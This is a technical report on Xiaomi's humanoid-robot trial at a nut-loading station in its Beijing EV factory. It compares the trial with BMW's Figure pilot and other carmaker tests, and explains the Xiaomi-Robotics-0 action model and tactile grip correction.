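# Xiaomi's trial of humanoid robots in its Beijing electric vehicle factory

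## The factory, the station and the measures used

In March 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, which has sold electric cars since 2024, reported that two of its own humanoid robots had worked autonomously for three hours at one station of its Beijing car factory. The robots loaded self-tapping nuts into equipment that fastens them to the floor of the car. According to Xiaomi's *2025 Annual Report*, they reached a success rate of 90.2% and kept to the production line's fastest takt time, 76 seconds. Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, announced the work in a post on 2 March. Zhang and Xing (2026) report in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* that Lei presented it as an internship and predicted that large numbers of humanoids would enter Xiaomi's factories within five years.

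### The Beijing factory

Xiaomi builds the SU7 sedan and the YU7 sport utility vehicle at a 718,000-square-metre site in Yizhuang, on the outskirts of Beijing. Internet Info Agency (2026) lists six workshops: die casting, stamping, body, painting, battery and general assembly. At its fastest, the factory finishes a car every 76 seconds. At that rate, a single line that never stopped would make about 415,000 cars a year. Xiaomi delivered 411,082 in 2025, so a second line very probably contributed. KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots*, which describes a visit around the time of the YU7's launch, mentions an almost complete second plant next door.

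Counts of the factory's robots vary. Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *Foreign Diplomats Experience "Fast & Furious" at Xiaomi EV Hyperfactory* (2024) gives more than 700 industrial robots on the lines, KrASIA gives 1,000, and Lei said 600 to 700 in February 2026. The counts may differ partly because some include the self-driving carts that carry parts between workshops. CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi can produce an SU7 every 76 seconds* (2024) lists 181 carts separately.

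*Inside Xiaomi's EV Factory* (Nepori, 2024) reports Xiaomi's claim that machines do 100% of the "key" processes in the body workshop and 91% of the work there overall. In February 2026, Lei spoke of 100% automation in assembly and inspection. However, KrASIA reports that the factory runs two shifts a day with 1,000 people on each, so 100% automation cannot mean that it has no workers.

It is harder to establish what those people do. Nepori, who toured the plant on a visitors' cart, saw few of them, some watching over the larger machines and others pushing side doors off a conveyor. A better clue is the list of jobs that Xiaomi has picked for its humanoids: loading nuts, carrying boxes of material, fitting the front badge and, since July 2026, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026)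 reports that Xiaomi compares its robots with the pass rate of human workers at the nut-loading station, which is direct evidence that people do that job. It is a reasonable guess that they do the others too. All of these jobs involve picking up loose or flexible things and moving them to where a machine or another worker needs them, the kind of work that car factories have found hardest to automate.

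The nut station is in the die-casting workshop, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*. The humanoids therefore work a few steps from some of the most heavily automated equipment in the plant. Die casting forces molten metal, here an aluminium alloy, into a steel mould under high pressure. Xiaomi's machine holds the mould shut with a force of 9,100 tonnes and produces the rear floor of the car in one piece. That piece replaces 72 parts that a conventional body shop would stamp and then weld together at some 840 points, and CarNewsChina reports that it is 17% lighter. An X-ray machine with an AI vision model then checks each casting for hidden flaws. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots to be deployed across its factories* (2025), Lei has said that this check takes two seconds and is ten times faster than a manual one.

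### The nut-loading station

Other parts of the car bolt to the cast floor, and each bolt needs a thread to grip. A self-tapping nut cuts its own thread into the casting as a machine drives it in, so the factory does not have to thread the casting first.

Xiaomi's English documents use two names for the part. The annual report calls it a "self-piercing nut", while the *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) calls it a "self-tapping threaded insert nut". In normal workshop usage these are different fasteners. A self-piercing nut punches its own hole through sheet metal. A threaded insert is a small sleeve with an outer thread that cuts into the wall of an existing hole and an inner thread that holds a bolt. The insert seems the better match for a thick casting, though the robots' task would be much the same with either.

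Xiaomi's engineers describe the task in a technical post. An automatic feeder presents the nuts one after another. The robot grasps each nut and places it on a fixture, which holds a part in an exact position for the next operation. A slide table and the station's own tightening equipment then do the fastening, so the humanoid only moves nuts from the feeder to the fixture.

The fixture makes the job demanding. Each nut has a spline, a ring of fine ridges on its inside, and must slide down over a locating pin until it sits properly. If the nut arrives slightly turned or tilted, it jams on the pin, and the tightening equipment, which cannot detect the nut's position, cannot tighten it.

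### Takt time and cycle time

A car line moves all the car bodies forward at the same pace. Xiaomi's plant relies less on a single long conveyor than older plants do, because self-driving carts bring many of the components to the robots, but its stations still have to keep pace with one another. Takt time is the interval at which the line must finish each car to meet its output target, and it equals the available working time divided by the number of cars planned. KrASIA puts the plant's output at roughly 1,000 cars a day. To build that many at a rate of one every 76 seconds, the line has to run for 76,000 seconds, or a little over 21 hours.

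Cycle time is the measured time that one station or worker takes to complete its task once, whereas takt time is calculated from customer orders. Several English-language reports of the trial give 76 seconds as the "cycle time", but Xiaomi's annual report gives it as the takt time.

A station can work faster than the takt time, but if it is consistently slower, it reduces the output of the whole line. If the takt time is 76 seconds, robots that hang the doors in about a minute, the time KrASIA reports from the Beijing plant, finish about 16 seconds early and wait for the next car. Their speed doesn't raise output, because the line still delivers one car every 76 seconds. If a later station has a cycle time of 80 seconds, it falls four seconds further behind with each car and is a whole car behind after 19. The stations after it have to wait, and those before it have to stop because there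 is nowhere to send the next body. The line's output drops from about 47 cars an hour to 45, however fast the other stations are.

CarNewsChina reported in 2024 that Xiaomi's casting machine took 100 seconds to make one rear floor, so a single machine would make 36 an hour for a line that can use 47. KrASIA's visitor saw finished castings travelling to three-tiered shelves above the shop floor. Such a store lets casting and assembly run at different speeds for a while, but it would eventually run out unless the machine ran for longer hours than the line or a second machine was added. A store of parts is equally useful when a worker's or robot's speed varies, because one slow cycle then does not stop the line.

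The 76-second figure is a best case, which Xiaomi's annual report calls the "fastest takt time". Nepori and CarNewsChina both equate it with 40 cars an hour, but that rate is one car every 90 seconds. The two figures agree only if the line is stopped for about a sixth of the time or often runs more slowly, and Xiaomi's wording is consistent with either. A robot that can keep up at 76 seconds has some time to spare whenever the line is slower.

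### Programmed arms and learned control

Nearly all of the factory's several hundred robots are conventional industrial arms, each bolted to one spot and following a path that an engineer has programmed in advance. These arms are fast and extremely repeatable. Nepori gives an accuracy of half a millimetre for fitting doors, bonnets and wings. But everything around the arm has to be equally exact, and fixtures, feeders and guide pins are there largely to hold each part where the program requires it to be. Many modern arms use cameras to correct for small shifts, but engineers still decide beforehand which variations the program can handle.

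Programmed machines adapt quickly to changes their engineers have planned for. Xiaomi's paint robots, for example, can switch to another colour in about 40 minutes. A job nobody planned for usually requires new tooling and new code.

Xiaomi's humanoid runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, so no engineer has to program the path to the fixture. The network learned from recorded examples and from trial and reward, and it works out each movement from the current sensor readings. This suits the nut station, where, as China EV Home's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* explains, the nut sits at a different angle in the gripper after every grasp and the magnetic pin pulls on it as it comes close. Xiaomi also puts touch sensors in the fingers, because changing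 light or a blocked view can make the camera images unreliable.

A programmed arm with a correctly placed part repeats the same movements every cycle, and when it fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty line of code or the worn component. A learned model moves slightly differently each time and fails irregularly. It may seat 15 nuts and jam the next one for no obvious reason. Engineers can measure how often that happens, but they cannot work it out by inspecting the program. A humanoid also has to keep its balance while its hands work, unlike an arm bolted in place. A learned model can control a fixed arm too, so whether the human shape justifies the added difficulty of balancing is a separate question from how the robot is controlled.

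### Success rate, intervention and mean time between failures

Because a learned robot fails unpredictably, a factory has to judge it by statistics, and three measures matter most.

Xiaomi's 90.2% two-sided success rate is the share of cycles in which the nuts on both sides of the station are placed correctly. This is stricter than measuring each side alone. If each side succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the other, both would succeed in about 90% of cycles (0.95 × 0.95).

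A 90% success rate is good in a laboratory, but in a factory that makes 1,000 cars a day it would leave 100 cars a day with a nut missing or badly seated, and a 99% rate would leave ten. Faults also accumulate along the line. If a car passed through 100 stations and each did its job correctly 99% of the time, only about 37 cars in 100 would reach the end without a fault. Xiaomi's appliance factory gives some idea of the standard the company is used to. According to the annual report, its first-pass yield for air conditioners is above 99.8%, meaning that fewer than two units in a thousand need rework. Lei wrote in the post of 2 March that a laboratory can accept 10,000 failures for one success, while a factory has to succeed 10,000 times out of 10,000.

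An intervention is any moment when a person steps in to correct, restart or remotely steer a robot. A success rate means little without a count of interventions. For example, a robot might seat 98% of its nuts while a technician straightens every tenth one by hand, and the factory would still have to pay that technician. The count also shows whether a robot can recover from its own mistakes, which matters because picking up a dropped nut and trying again takes a few seconds, whereas calling for help can take minutes.

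Mean time between failures is the average running time from one failure to the next. A robot that stops twice in an eight-hour shift has a mean time between failures of four hours. This measure can reveal problems that barely show in the success rate. Even if two robots both succeed 98% of the time, a production manager would much prefer one that occasionally misplaces a nut and carries on to one that works perfectly for hours, then overheats and freezes for ten minutes. With a takt time of 76 seconds and no stock to draw on, the line loses almost eight cars during that stop.

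It also takes the longest of the three to measure. A robot that stopped at random, once every ten hours on average, would still have about a three in four chance of finishing a three-hour test without stopping. Telling it apart from a robot that stops once in a thousand hours would take about 30 to 50 hours of running, and confirming the thousand-hour figure on a single robot would take months.

In his post, Lei named mean time between failures and the success rate on single tasks as the key indicators, and said both were steadily improving. Three days later, TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) noted that Xiaomi had not disclosed how often operators stepped in during the three hours.

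## Earlier pilots: carmakers that brought in other firms' humanoids

Carmakers had been testing humanoid robots for about two years before Xiaomi's trial. A few, including Tesla, were building their own, but many brought in robots from specialist firms. BMW ran the best documented of these pilots at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, using robots from Figure, a California start-up that Brett Adcock founded in 2022. Both companies have published accounts of the pilot, and a reporter checked some of the early claims with BMW while it was still running. For the other pilots, most of the evidence comes from the firms that sell the robots.

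### The sheet-metal job at Spartanburg

Figure announced the agreement with BMW in January 2024, and neither company disclosed its price or duration. In August 2024 BMW Group reported that Figure's second model, Figure 02, had completed a first trial of several weeks. A longer deployment followed, lasting 11 months according to Figure and ten according to BMW. Figure published the fullest account of it, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, in November 2025 as it retired the model.

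Figure 02 worked in the body shop, where sheet-metal panels become the car's shell. It took over a worker's job of moving parts from racks or bins to a welding fixture. In each cycle it picked up three parts, walked with them to an enclosed work cell and set them down once the fixture's door had opened. It had about two seconds to place each part within 5 millimetres of its correct position. Conventional six-axis arms then welded the parts and fed them into the main line. Figure estimates that the robot took 1.2 million steps and covered more than 200 miles, which comes to about 40 steps and 11 metres per car.

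Figure set a target for each of three measures:

- Cycle time: 84 seconds in total, of which 37 seconds were for loading after the door opened. That leaves 47 seconds for fetching the parts and everything else. The total is eight seconds longer than Xiaomi's fastest takt time.
- Placement accuracy: all three parts correctly loaded in more than 99% of cycles per shift. As with Xiaomi's two-sided rate, one misplaced part makes the whole cycle a failure, so each single placement had to succeed about 99.7% of the time. A ten-hour shift holds about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so the target allowed roughly four bad ones.
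- Interventions: none per shift. Figure counts the times a person has to pause or reset the robot, which may leave out corrections by hand and remote steering.

Nobody outside the two companies knows whether the robots met these targets. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots and that Figure shared no data on how well they performed.

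Figure reported that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, and loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 X3 sport utility vehicles. BMW Group, the customer, gave the same totals on 27 February 2026. The hours are equivalent to 125 full shifts, or 25 working weeks, which fits Figure's remark that it learned from "six months of daily runtime". The earlier months of the deployment must have been spent mostly on testing.

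At three parts per cycle, the 90,000 parts took about 30,000 cycles, one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds, compared with the required 84. The Spartanburg average was therefore about 720 parts per ten-hour shift, when the required pace would have given about 1,290. Many cycles may have run over, or the robots may have spent much of the time not loading parts. If every cycle took 84 seconds, loading took about 700 hours, and the other 550 went on something else, such as waiting for the line, standing still after a fault or practising. Figure does not break the hours down, so the share of the gap caused by the robots is unknown.

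Figure describes hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no count, so its mean time between failures can't be compared with other companies'. It says the forearm failed most often. Figure had to fit three degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving, usually one for each joint) into a tight space that also had to shed heat. A small circuit board in the forearm relayed signals between the robot's main computer and the wrist motors. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed that board and the cables that flexed as the wrist moved, and connected each motor controller directly to the main computer. This is the most specific information Figure has disclosed about reliability, and engineers would be unlikely to find such a fault without months of daily use.

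BMW's conclusions were favourable but general. It had chosen the body shop because that area was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines. It found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to stable shift work faster than expected, and that the IT, safety and logistics departments needed to be involved early. It also wrote that the pilot had shown "measurable added value", but it didn't say what it had measured and published no figures for savings in labour or money.

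### The dispute over what counted as production

Figure's public statements described much more than its robots were doing in the plant. *Figure*, Zou's research profile for a venture firm, records a November 2024 update in which the company reported that its Figure 02 robots at Spartanburg were making 1,000 placements a day, completely autonomously. In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. In early March he told a conference that the robots were running there every day.

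For the Fortune article *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI...*, Del Rey (2025) asked BMW about these claims. Steve Wilson, a spokesperson, replied in February that only one Figure robot worked in the plant at a time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours. In March, BMW moved the work into live production, still with a single robot doing the same task. On 31 March Adcock posted a video of the station with the words "This isn't a test". A second robot stood idle beside the first, and BMW would not tell Del Rey whether it was a reserve or a prop.

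Adcock and Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions before publication. Afterwards, Adcock said the article contained "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and that the company's lawyers would pursue all available remedies, including defamation claims. The Mimic, a small website that quotes his reply, reports that no lawsuit has come to light.

The evidence favours BMW's version of what the robots were doing in February 2025. BMW ran the plant, and Figure's later report fits its account. According to that report, the robots reached Spartanburg within six months of Figure first switching on the model and were fully deployed on an active line within ten, so testing lasted around four months. If the 11 months ended shortly before the report appeared, full deployment began in about April 2025, soon after the change that Wilson described. If BMW's account is right, the 1,000 daily placements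 of November 2024 were practice.

By the autumn a Figure robot had done real production work, day after day, on a scale that BMW confirms. Del Rey's article neither claims nor shows that the pilot was a sham. Adcock was wrong about the timing, the number of robots and the breadth of the job, since the "end-to-end operations" were one loading task at one station.

### BMW after Figure 02

BMW has since given Figure a different job. In June 2026 Figure 03 arrived in Hall 52 at Spartanburg, where it sequences parts, putting them in the order the assembly line will need them. Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the parts arrive unsorted in large containers. The robot picks them out and places them in a trolley, which an automated vehicle takes to the workers on the line.

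This is harder than loading a welding fixture in that the parts lie at different angles and partly hide one another. The timing may be easier, though, because a trolley filled a few minutes early provides a small store of parts.

Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a "first demonstration" and says the robot can also pull a heavy metal cart while stepping and shifting its balance. It does not report the robot's speed, success rate or running time. In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, BMW said it was still validating the application and had no target numbers of robots to announce. The article also reports that Figure 03 works for four to five hours on a charge before a second robot takes over. Continuously staffing one position therefore takes two robots, not counting spares for breakdowns.

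At its Leipzig plant, BMW chose a different supplier, Hexagon Robotics, whose AEON robot rolls on wheels. According to heise online's *Pilot project*, AEON is 1.65 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and has 34 degrees of freedom, including those in its hands. BMW assesses each candidate robot on paper, tests it in a laboratory on real BMW tasks, tests it briefly in a plant, and only then starts a pilot. AEON had its first short test at Leipzig in December 2025 and was due for another from April 2026. BMW intends to use it to assemble high-voltage batteries and make components.

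The pilot phase began in June 2026, as dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026) reported. Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026) announced on 12 June that AEON had begun "performing production tasks" in the plant, and also that it would be "deployed in production by the end of 2026". Both can be true if the first means that AEON was trying out production tasks and the second means that the plant would rely on it for them. At that point, the battery work had not yet moved into the factory from a separate workshop, the Innovation Garage. The announcement contains no output figures.

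### UBTech in Chinese car plants

UBTech, a Shenzhen company that makes the Walker S series for factories, was the most active supplier in China. It took its robots to many plants in quick succession, whereas Figure had stayed at one station. In early 2024 UBTech showed a Walker S checking door locks and seat belts and fitting a badge to a car on the line of the electric carmaker NIO. Later that year the robot's successor, the Walker S1, started training at BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, where it moved boxes alongside self-driving vehicles. In March 2025 UBTech announced that dozens of Walker S1 robots were working together at the Ningbo factory of Zeekr, a Geely brand. The robots sorted parts, carried loads in pairs and practised assembly.

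Most of the information about these pilots comes from company announcements. UBTech reported that the first stage of training at BYD had doubled the robots' efficiency and made them 30% more stable, but the doubling is hard to interpret without the starting figure. For the Zeekr pilot, UBTech described the tasks and the software that coordinated the robots. Videos show that the robots could do these tasks at least once.

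The most useful figure comes from Michael Tam, UBTech's chief brand officer, who told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's newer Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only at certain jobs, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The company hoped to reach 80% by 2027. Tam's figure is an estimate with no published test behind it, but UBTech has an incentive to overstate productivity, so a figure this low is more believable than most claims in this field.

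How much a robot's slowness matters depends on the job. At a station tied to the line, a robot that takes twice as long as a person can't keep up if the person needed most of the takt time. Speed matters less for stacking boxes, because a plant can add robots or run them for longer. A robot that works at 40% of human pace for 20 hours a day moves as many boxes as a person does in an eight-hour shift. That probably explains why so many of these pilots involve boxes.

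UBTech's orders grew much faster than the evidence that its robots are useful in car plants. The company reported orders worth more than a billion yuan for Walker robots in 2025, but several of the largest came from data-collection centres, where people use the robots to record training data.

### Mercedes-Benz, Toyota Canada and Fulin

Mercedes-Benz announced an agreement with the Texas company Apptronik in March 2024. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, was to bring parts to the production line and inspect them. A year later Mercedes took a stake in the company and said it was training the robots at its Berlin-Marienfelde site. Workers there controlled the robots remotely, a method called teleoperation, to record examples for them to learn from. Mercedes gave no figures for the robots' working hours, output or success rate.

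Toyota's Canadian subsidiary moved more slowly but arguably got further. It tested Digit, a two-legged robot from the Oregon firm Agility Robotics, for about a year, and in February 2026 it signed a contract to use a small number of them at its Woodstock plant in Ontario. Digit's job is to unload plastic containers of parts from an automated tugger, a small vehicle that pulls trailers around the factory. Toyota did not publish the results of its test, but it presumably saw some benefit, since it went on to sign the contract.

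Agility also had a longer record outside the car industry. Del Rey mentions its contract to move containers in a warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx, and by late 2025 Agility reported that Digit had moved more than 100,000 of them there. That total is close to Figure's 90,000 parts, but the containers are all alike and have sides made for gripping, so moving them requires much less dexterity than loading sheet metal.

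The largest order in this group came from a car-parts supplier rather than a carmaker. In August 2025 the Shanghai company AgiBot announced that Fulin Precision, in Sichuan, would take almost 100 of its A2-W robots to carry boxes of parts. That is far more than the one or two robots at Spartanburg, but it is the number ordered, not the number installed. The A2-W also avoids the problem of balance because its humanoid upper body sits on a wheeled base.

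### What an observer could have believed in February 2026

BMW published its account of Spartanburg three days before Lei Jun's post of 2 March. By then, the pilots gave good reason to think that a humanoid could do one simple job in a working car plant for months. BMW had confirmed the hours and the parts, and neither company had an obvious motive to make up repeated forearm failures.

The evidence that the robots did their jobs well was much weaker. Figure had published a 99% target for placement accuracy but no result. The only public estimate of speed relative to a human worker came from UBTech, which put it at half or less. The Spartanburg totals implied an average rate well below the required one, though they didn't show why. It was also unclear how much human help the robots needed, and there was almost no information about cost.

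Experience with Figure also suggested asking the factory what a robot was doing before believing the company that built it. If a carmaker tested its own robot in its own plant, there would be no second company to ask. But a success rate achieved on any working line, even one as low as 90%, would be more information than BMW and Figure had disclosed after 1,250 hours.

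## The robots and control software Xiaomi had built by February 2026

Xiaomi built its first robots to demonstrate its technology. In August 2021 the company released CyberDog, a four-legged robot for developers and enthusiasts, in a run of 1,000. A year later Lei Jun presented CyberOne, a humanoid 1.77 metres tall with 21 degrees of freedom, which walked onto the stage and handed him a flower. CyberOne showed that Xiaomi could build a robot that walked on two legs, but not that it could do useful work with its hands.

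By February 2026 Xiaomi had published papers on software for manual work: a VLA called Xiaomi-Robotics-0, a program called TacRefineNet that corrects a robot's grip by touch, and a method for improving a VLA through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Xiaomi has given only an outline of the software that keeps its humanoid upright.

### Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and its training data

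*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them belong to a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. For this part, Xiaomi used Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model of about 4 billion parameters that the Chinese company Alibaba had released openly.

The vision-language model can recognise objects and follow instructions, but representing smooth motion as text loses precision because text has a limited set of symbols. Xiaomi therefore added a much smaller network, a diffusion transformer, to generate the movements. This network receives the vision-language model's internal results for the camera images and the instruction, along with the current state of the robot's joints. It then predicts a short sequence of future movements all at once, called an action chunk.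 In the tests on real robots, a chunk had 30 steps and covered one second.

The training data included about 200 million time steps of robot movement. Some came from public collections, such as DROID and MolmoAct. Xiaomi's staff recorded the rest, none of it in a car factory, by remotely steering robots to take Lego models apart for 338 hours and fold towels for 400 hours. At 30 steps a second, those 738 hours come to about 80 million steps, or two-fifths of the total.

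Recording 738 hours would take one person about 92 eight-hour days, so the method would be expensive for a factory that needed several hundred hours for every new station. The amount needed may be falling. In an April update to its project page, Xiaomi (2026) reported that 20 hours of recordings had been enough to teach the model to put earbuds into their charging case. The evidence of how well it does this is limited to one run, in which the robot packed three sets without a failure.

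Xiaomi also trained the model on more than 80 million samples that pair images with text, including captions, questions about pictures, exercises in locating objects and questions about what a robot should do next. These samples are meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. To check their effect, Cai and colleagues trained a version on robot data alone, and it scored zero on all ten of their image-and-language tests.

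With the image-and-text samples included, the model kept most of Qwen's abilities, though the paper's claim that it "matches" Qwen is generous. It scored lower on nine of the ten tests, and on questions about charts it fell from 76.8 to 59.2. It scored higher only on a test of reasoning about physical scenes, with 40.8 against Qwen's 40.0, a lead of about three answers out of 400. Reading charts matters little for a robot that loads nuts, and the model's scores on recognising objects fell much less.

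### The two pre-training steps

Pre-training gives the model general skills before anyone adapts it to a particular robot. In the first step, Xiaomi trained the vision-language model itself to predict movements, using one image-and-text sample for every six robot samples.

Two operators may do the same task differently, one reaching around a box from the left and the other from the right. A network trained to match both may predict the average, which would hit the box. To avoid this, Xiaomi had the model output several candidate chunks at once, each with a score. Training compared all the candidates with the operator's recorded movement but corrected only the closest one, so different candidates could specialise in different ways of doing the task. The model also learned to score each candidate by its predicted distance from the recorded movement.

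In the second step, Xiaomi kept the vision-language model's parameters fixed and trained the diffusion transformer from scratch on all the robot data. The vision-language model now stopped producing candidate movements and only interpreted the images and the instruction, in a form that the first step had made more useful for controlling a robot. Keeping its parameters fixed also preserved the abilities it already had.

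In a third stage, post-training, Xiaomi adapts the model to one robot by unfreezing all the parameters and training them only on that robot's recordings. Xiaomi post-trained the model separately for the Lego and towel tasks. The Lego task took 40,000 training updates and the towel task took 80,000.

### Flow matching

The diffusion transformer generates movements by flow matching. It starts with a chunk of random numbers and gradually shifts them until they form a usable sequence of movements. During training, it learns which way to shift them.

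Let *a* be a chunk that a human operator recorded and *ε* a chunk of random numbers of the same size. Training mixes the two:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture *x* is pure noise, and as τ approaches 1 it becomes almost identical to the recording. In between, *x* moves along a straight line from the noise to the recording, with a constant velocity of a − ε. The network receives *x* and τ, along with the camera images *o*, the instruction *l* and the joint state *s*, and estimates this velocity. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate *v* and the true value:

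L = ‖v(o, l, s, x, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

Suppose a chunk consisted of a single number, the operator moved the gripper 4 millimetres and the random number was −1. The velocity is then 4 − (−1) = 5. When the robot is working, there is no recording, so the network starts from −1 and estimates the velocity. Xiaomi's model takes five steps, each covering a fifth of the distance. If the network estimates a velocity of 5 every time, each step adds 1, and the value passes through 0, 1, 2 and 3 to reach 4. A real chunk contains hundreds of numbers, and the network shifts them all together.

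The random start solves the problem of the box in another way. Some starting values lead to a path around the left side and others to a path around the right, so the network can reproduce both without averaging them. This takes more computing time, because the action network has to run five times for every chunk. Xiaomi kept the network to 16 layers to limit the delay. On an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for desktop computers, the model takes 80 milliseconds to produce a chunk.

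### Moving while the model computes

The simplest way to use such a model is synchronous execution, in which the robot carries out part of a chunk, stops while the model computes the next one, and then moves again. If the robot used ten steps of each chunk, it would move for 333 milliseconds and then wait for 80, standing still about a fifth of the time.

In asynchronous execution, the robot continues the old chunk while the model computes the new one. This removes the pauses, but the camera images the model starts from are out of date by the time it finishes, and the new chunk may not continue the robot's current movement. A sudden switch could jerk the arm into a position unlike anything in the training data, where the model's predictions are less reliable.

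Xiaomi solves this by committing the robot to a few steps in advance, an approach that builds on earlier work at the American company Physical Intelligence. The model receives these steps as the fixed beginning of the new chunk and generates the rest to follow on from them. The committed steps have to last at least as long as the computation, which takes 80 milliseconds. At 30 steps a second, that equals 2.4 steps, so the robot has to commit to at least three, which last 100 milliseconds.

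If the robot uses ten steps of a chunk before it asks for the next one, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The robot carries out steps 1 to 10 of the old chunk.
2. The model takes the latest camera images and starts computing. It receives steps 11, 12 and 13 of the old chunk as the first three steps of the new one.
3. The robot carries out steps 11, 12 and 13. The new chunk is ready before step 13 ends.
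4. The robot continues with the fourth step of the new chunk, which follows directly from the movement it has just made.

During training, Xiaomi randomly varied the number of committed steps between zero and six. Six steps last 200 milliseconds, so the same model should work on a computer less than half as fast. That is useful for a humanoid, which may have to carry its computer.

A robot's movement at one moment usually resembles its movement a thirtieth of a second earlier, so the model can make fairly accurate predictions in training by continuing the committed steps and paying little attention to the camera images. On a real robot, this fails as soon as something unexpected happens. If a nut slips, for example, the arm may carry on as if the nut were still in place.

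Xiaomi's main countermeasure is a change to the network's attention, the mechanism that controls which parts of the input each part of the output can draw on. Normally, every step in the chunk can draw on all the steps before it, including the committed ones. Xiaomi's altered attention mask, which it calls Λ-shaped, limits each new step to the few steps immediately before it, plus the images, the instruction and the joint state. Only the first new steps can still draw directly on the committed ones, which keeps the join smooth, so later steps have to rely more on the images. The mask probably weakens the shortcut but doesn't eliminate it, since information can still pass from one step to the next through the network's 16 layers.

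Cai and colleagues also helped the network tell committed steps from new ones, and gave more weight in training to examples where its predictions were far from the recorded movement. On its project page, Xiaomi lists another measure, hiding some of the committed steps at random but always leaving the last few visible.

### Test results for Xiaomi-Robotics-0

In simulation, the model did better than the published models that Cai and colleagues compared it with. It succeeded in 98.7% of attempts on LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm handles various objects. The next best model reached 98.2%, and five others were above 96%, so LIBERO no longer separates good models very well.

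SimplerEnv is a harder benchmark that tests models in simulation after they have trained on recordings from real robots. With a simulated Google robot, the model succeeded in 85.5% of attempts when the scene looked like the robot's real surroundings. When the benchmark varied the scene's appearance, the model succeeded in 74.7%, compared with the previous best of 63.0%. The drop of almost 11 points between the two conditions matters for a factory, where the light changes and people and parts move in and out of view.

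CALVIN, a third benchmark, gives the model five instructions in a row. The model completed an average of 4.80 in surroundings it had trained in and 4.75 in new ones.

The real-robot tests used two fixed arms with six joints each. A camera on each wrist gave a close view, and a third showed the whole scene. The robot had no legs and did not have to balance. The model used only the cameras and joint readings, with no touch sensors.

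In the Lego task, the arms took apart structures of up to 20 bricks and sorted the bricks into bins by colour. Another version of the task used 34 bricks, some loose and some joined in twos and threes. Across all the trials, each method was given 417 bricks. Xiaomi compared its asynchronous model with three others: a synchronous version, a version that used the committed steps but not Xiaomi's remedies for copying, and π0.5, a synchronous model from Physical Intelligence.

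The two synchronous models sorted a slightly larger share of the bricks correctly. According to Cai and colleagues, asynchronous models react more slowly and therefore grip less precisely. Tension then builds between the brick and the gripper, and the brick can shoot off the table. But Xiaomi's asynchronous model sorted the most bricks per minute, because it didn't stop to compute.

Giving up some accuracy for speed suits a test that counts correct bricks per minute, because a fast robot can lose a few bricks and still score higher. On a car line, a slower, more accurate robot would be better if it still finished within the takt time.

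In the towel-folding test, each method ran for two half-hour sessions with six different towels, and any fold that took more than two minutes counted as a failure. Xiaomi's asynchronous model folded 1.2 towels a minute, and the other three methods folded about 1.0. Each method was tested for only an hour, so luck may account for some of the difference.

The asynchronous version without Xiaomi's remedies sometimes gripped several layers of towel at once, so the towel stayed folded when the robot flung it out to flatten it. The robot then kept flinging the towel without changing its grip, as it would if it were copying its earlier movements. Xiaomi's full model avoided this. At a nut station, a robot with the same weakness might keep pressing a jammed nut against the pin.

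Xiaomi released six versions of the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. One is the pre-trained model, and the other five are adapted to the simulation benchmarks. Outsiders can use them to check the simulation scores, but not the behaviour of a factory robot.

### TacRefineNet: correcting a grip by touch

Cameras help least when a hand closes on an object, because the fingers cover it. Depth cameras also measure thin or shiny parts poorly.

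*TacRefineNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that corrects the grip without cameras. It runs on a five-fingered hand with 11 degrees of freedom. Motors drive six of the joints, and the others move with them. Each fingertip has a grid of 11 by 9 pressure sensors, spaced about 1.1 millimetres apart. The 99 readings form a small image of where and how hard the fingertip presses on the object.

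A person first places the hand in the desired grip and records the pressure images and finger positions as the target. When the robot later grips the object, the network compares the current images and finger positions with the target and calculates how the wrist should move. The hand opens, the wrist moves as calculated, and the hand grips again. In the tests, the robot could repeat this loop up to five times. The robot moves its whole hand because its fingers cannot move independently enough to shift an object within the grip.

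Xiaomi generated the training data in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated hand gripped five thin plates, five discs and five rods in many positions, producing 156,007 samples, or about 10,000 per object. Any two samples for the same object can serve as a current grip and a target, and the difference between the wrist positions gives the right correction. Holding back a tenth of the samples for checking still leaves almost 90 million pairs per object. Xiaomi then ran the network on the real hand without further training.

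Touch can detect only errors that change the pressure on the fingertips. If a hand slides along a smooth, even rod, the pressure images stay the same, so the network cannot detect the error. Wang and colleagues therefore had it correct only detectable errors, which for a rod meant one direction of movement and one of tilt.

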